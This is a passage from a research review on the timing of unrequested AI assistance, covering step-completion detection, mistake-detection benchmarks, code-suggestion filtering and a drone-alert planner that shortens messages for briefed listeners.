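If someone finishes a step and takes ten seconds to ask for the next one, a model that detects that the step is done after 1.5 seconds can save 8.5 of those seconds, or 85%. An intervention is premature if the model moves on while the step is unfinished or wrong.

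The researchers compared the models with a timer that moved on from each step after the time an expert had taken on it, or a few seconds later.

| Method | Steps with a premature intervention | Share of possible time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Timer set to the expert's time | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Timer set to the expert's time plus 10 seconds | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4, shown an image every second | 20.4% | 32.3% |
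| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown video every second | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to look again | 11.0% | 31.9% |

Few of the methods beat the timer. In one that did, Gemini estimated how long the step would take, waited that long and then checked whether the person had finished. Checking less often probably helped, since each check is another chance to conclude too soon that the step is done.

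Accuracy on single questions can mislead. Gemini with video was right 82.6% of the time when asked whether a step was complete, the highest figure in the main results. But it would have moved on too soon in almost half of the steps, because a single wrong yes is enough to trigger the next step. Waiting for two or three yeses in a row reduced premature interventions in some cases, but it could also reduce the time saved.

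Andrist and colleagues left out slower reasoning models and did not count the tested models' response time, so a live assistant would save somewhat less than these figures suggest.

### Looking at the work or at the clock

A timer can also score well on other benchmarks. In *Speak When You See It*, Chen (2026) reports that a rule that raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step, without using the video, scored an F1 of 0.373 for detecting mistakes. The best published score on that benchmark was 0.27. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of mistakes caught with the share of alarms that were right.

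It would be a bad assistant because it interrupts every step and never confirms a finished step in time. But Chen found that, for every published result on that benchmark, some method that ignored the video balanced the two tasks at least as well. One reason is that the benchmark accepts any alarm within 15 seconds of the marked mistake, so an alarm raised after a well-chosen delay often falls within that window.

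Chen then trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording, one where the person had finished a step and one where they had not. Both moments were equally far into the step, so the model could not use elapsed time to tell them apart. On a benchmark it had not trained on, this model confirmed 59% of correctly performed steps in time. A published model with the same starting point, trained on about 25,000 other examples, confirmed 30%. Adding the pairs reduced the share of checks that raised a false alarm from 18% to 7%. Poor timing therefore seems to be partly a training problem, though even the improved model failed to confirm about two in five correct steps in time.

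An assistant that always knew when a step was finished would still have to decide whether to speak. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied recordings of human instructors who watched by camera as people worked. Instructors said nothing after 69.6% of completed steps when people had the recipe in advance and worked at their own pace, but after only 21.9% when people depended on them for each step. An assistant that announced the next step every time would mostly be interrupting people who already had the recipe needlessly.

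Zhao and colleagues identify three times for unrequested advice: the first sign that it may be needed, the point when there is enough evidence that it is, and the last moment when it is still useful. For the warfarin alert, these might be when the doctor enters the diagnosis, picks the antibiotic and signs the order. Advice scores highest at the second time and lower the further it is from that time. The researchers checked their approach against ratings of 79 instructors' remarks, each placed at six possible times. It matched the ratings better than a fixed window around the moment the instructor actually spoke, but the only raters were three researchers.

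### Models that hardly speak

The AI interrupted early in PITCH, but other tests found that it often missed the moment to interrupt. In *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark of everyday assistance, Gemini 3.8 Live answered 78% of questions accurately, but when it had to step in unasked, it caught only 3.4% of the occasions that called for help.

In *EgoVoice*, Kim (2026) tested live voice models from Google and OpenAI on recordings of people being guided through physical tasks. The models spoke at about the right time for only around 2% of the human instructor's remarks. These services respond mainly when the user speaks, and people working with their hands are often silent. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) found that models specially trained to take the initiative can also be too quiet, perhaps because their training did not balance silence and speech properly.

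Whether an AI model speaks too early can therefore depend on how it is set up. A model that has a message ready and must decide at every turn whether to post it tends to post too soon, while one that waits for the user to talk may never start. Developers can adjust the timing more easily if they separate deciding whether to speak from writing the message. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026) describes a system built this way. The separation made its decisions considerably more accurate and gave its developers an adjustable threshold for speaking, which the cost-benefit view requires.

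Telling the system what to look for also helps. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026), training a separate timing model raised the F1 score by 11.9 percentage points when the system had a specific goal, but by only 4.7 when it had a general role. A hospital might get better timing by giving an advisor a list of dangerous errors than by asking it to help wherever it can.

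### Reading a programmer's behavior

An assistant can also judge the moment by what the person is doing. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that decides, before the AI has written a code suggestion, whether to offer one. The filter uses signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent responses to suggestions, and never reads the code. If it estimates the chance of acceptance at 10% or less, the assistant stays silent.

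The researchers tried the filter at their own research center over four months. Before they switched it on, programmers accepted 18.4% of 2,319 suggestions. Afterwards, it blocked 35% of requests, and programmers accepted 34.2% of the remaining suggestions. Only nine people used the assistant regularly, and no comparison group worked without the filter.

Blocking bad suggestions can explain only part of the increase. Even if the filter had blocked only suggestions that programmers would have rejected, acceptance would have risen from 18.4% to about 28% (18.4 ÷ 0.65), six points short of the actual rate. Fewer interruptions may have made the programmers more willing to consider the next suggestion, as in Steyvers and Mayer's simulation. Or they may have been working on different tasks or grown used to the tool.

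The strongest predictor of whether a programmer would accept a suggestion was whether they had accepted recent ones. Programmers who were typing fast without pausing, or often using the editor's help and repair functions, were less likely to accept. Al Awad and colleagues suggest that heavy use of those functions may be a sign of difficulty. If so, the filter would show fewer suggestions just when the programmer was struggling. That may be fine for code suggestions, but a similar filter in a hospital would send the fewest warnings to the doctors who dismissed the most, including any who were wrong to dismiss them.

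The company behind the code editor Cursor trained its assistant on which suggestions programmers accepted or rejected. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the new version makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. This implies that programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but see a fifth fewer. They therefore get the same help with fewer interruptions, if the accepted suggestions are as useful as before. They may not be, because aiming for acceptance alone can favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted code programmers keep.

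### Saying less to people who know more

Spoken advice takes time, so a long message can finish too late even if it starts on time. Kim measured whether each instruction ended before the person began the relevant action. When a synthetic voice was added to an existing text-based assistant, 62% of the instructions that started on time were still playing when the person acted. For models trained on human instructors' speech, the figure was 24–28%.

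An assistant can shorten its messages by leaving out what the person already knows. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested this in *Must AI Spell It Out?* with 114 people who monitored four simulated drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as battery levels and wind speeds, and participants had to click on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Beforehand, participants read a briefing that covered either most of the coming problems or only a few.

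Half of the participants had a voice assistant that described every problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The others had a planner that chose which problems to mention and how fully to describe them. If the briefing had covered a failing battery on drone 3, the planner might just say "battery low."

The planner predicts how a listener will understand a message:

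L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) × P(p)

Here u is the message and p is a problem it could refer to. L(p | u) is the probability that the listener takes u to refer to p. It is proportional to S(u | p), the probability that a speaker would use u to refer to p, multiplied by P(p), the probability the listener assigned to p before receiving the message.

Suppose "battery low" could mean drone 2 or drone 3, and a speaker would be equally likely to say it about either. A listener whose briefing makes drone 3 nine times as likely as drone 2 has a 90% chance of picking drone 3. A listener with no briefing has a 50% chance of picking the right one.

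The speaker then weighs how well the listener will understand against C(u), the cost of the message, such as the time it takes to say:

value of a message = log L(p | u) − C(u)

If the short message costs 0.3 and the full one 0.6 (invented figures), the values are as follows, and the higher one is better.

| | "Battery low" | "Drone 3, battery low" |
|---|---|---|
| Briefed listener | −0.41 | −0.60 |
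| Unbriefed listener | −0.99 | −0.60 |

The planner should therefore use the short message for the briefed listener and name the drone for the other listener. In *Planning Ahead with RSA*, Das, Duff and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to a series of alerts, where time saved on one message can be used for the next. They tested the planner only on simulated listeners.

### What the drone experiment found

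People with the planner caught more problems, mainly when the briefing had told them little.

| Briefing | Problems caught with the planner | Problems caught with full alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Covered most problems | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Covered few problems | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| All scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. Participants also found the planner helpful in more scenes (93%, compared with 84%) and did not report significantly more mental effort. But one complained that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down."

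People usually understood the short alerts. Their first click after one was correct 92.7% of the time, although the words alone would have led them to a correct number only 29% of the time. After a short alert ended, they took 620 milliseconds longer to find the right number than after a full one, because they still had to work out which drone it referred to. But the short alerts were 1,148 milliseconds shorter on average, so people still found the right number about 520 milliseconds sooner, measured from the start of the alert.

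This comparison probably overstates how well the short alerts worked. The planner tended to use them for problems that people had reason to expect, and people might have found those sooner anyway. A short alert could also refer to several problems, and clicking on any of them counted as success. A fairer test would randomly assign short and full alerts to the same problems.

Choosing which problems to mention may have mattered more than shortening the alerts. The planner warned people about 94% of the problems missing from their briefing, while the other assistant warned them about 38%. The other assistant also spent its time on early problems and gave no spoken warning of the last ones in a scene. People caught 47% of those late problems with the other assistant and 90% with the planner. An assistant that named every problem in full but skipped those already in the briefing might have closed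 much of the gap. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of shorter wording from that of the planner's other choices.

The planner also had exact information about what each person had read, whereas an advisor in a clinic would have to guess. If it wrongly assumed that the doctor had the patient's warfarin in mind, it might display only "bleeding risk," and the doctor could take this for a routine caution about the antibiotic. Leaving out the word "warfarin" gains very little, because it takes almost no time to read on a screen. Leaving out a whole alert saves more time but is riskier if the guess is wrong. Short cockpit commands such as "climb" avoid the risk of misreading because they are complete instructions, and the pilot does not have to work out what they refer to.

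### From recordings to real work

In PITCH and the video-based tests, people had finished the task before the AI took part, so its instructions could not confuse them by coming too early or help them avoid their next mistake. These tests can show that a model speaks at the wrong time, but not how much harm this does or whether people would adapt to it.

The drone experiment was interactive, but its participants were paid volunteers who played a game for about 40 minutes. An experienced controller might need fewer words than they did, or might refuse to rely on a vague alert when lives were at stake. Nobody used the planner long enough to show whether they would start to ignore it or assume that anything it left out was safe. The field study of how developers responded to unrequested offers involved real work but lasted only five days.

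The results for particular models will also go out of date. The step-completion study used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models may be better at following a task. But a newer model can still lack good timing, as Gemini 3.8 Live's results in *Omni-Life* show. A hospital could check its own advisor's timing in shadow mode, by comparing when the advisor would have spoken with when the doctor picked the drug and signed the order.
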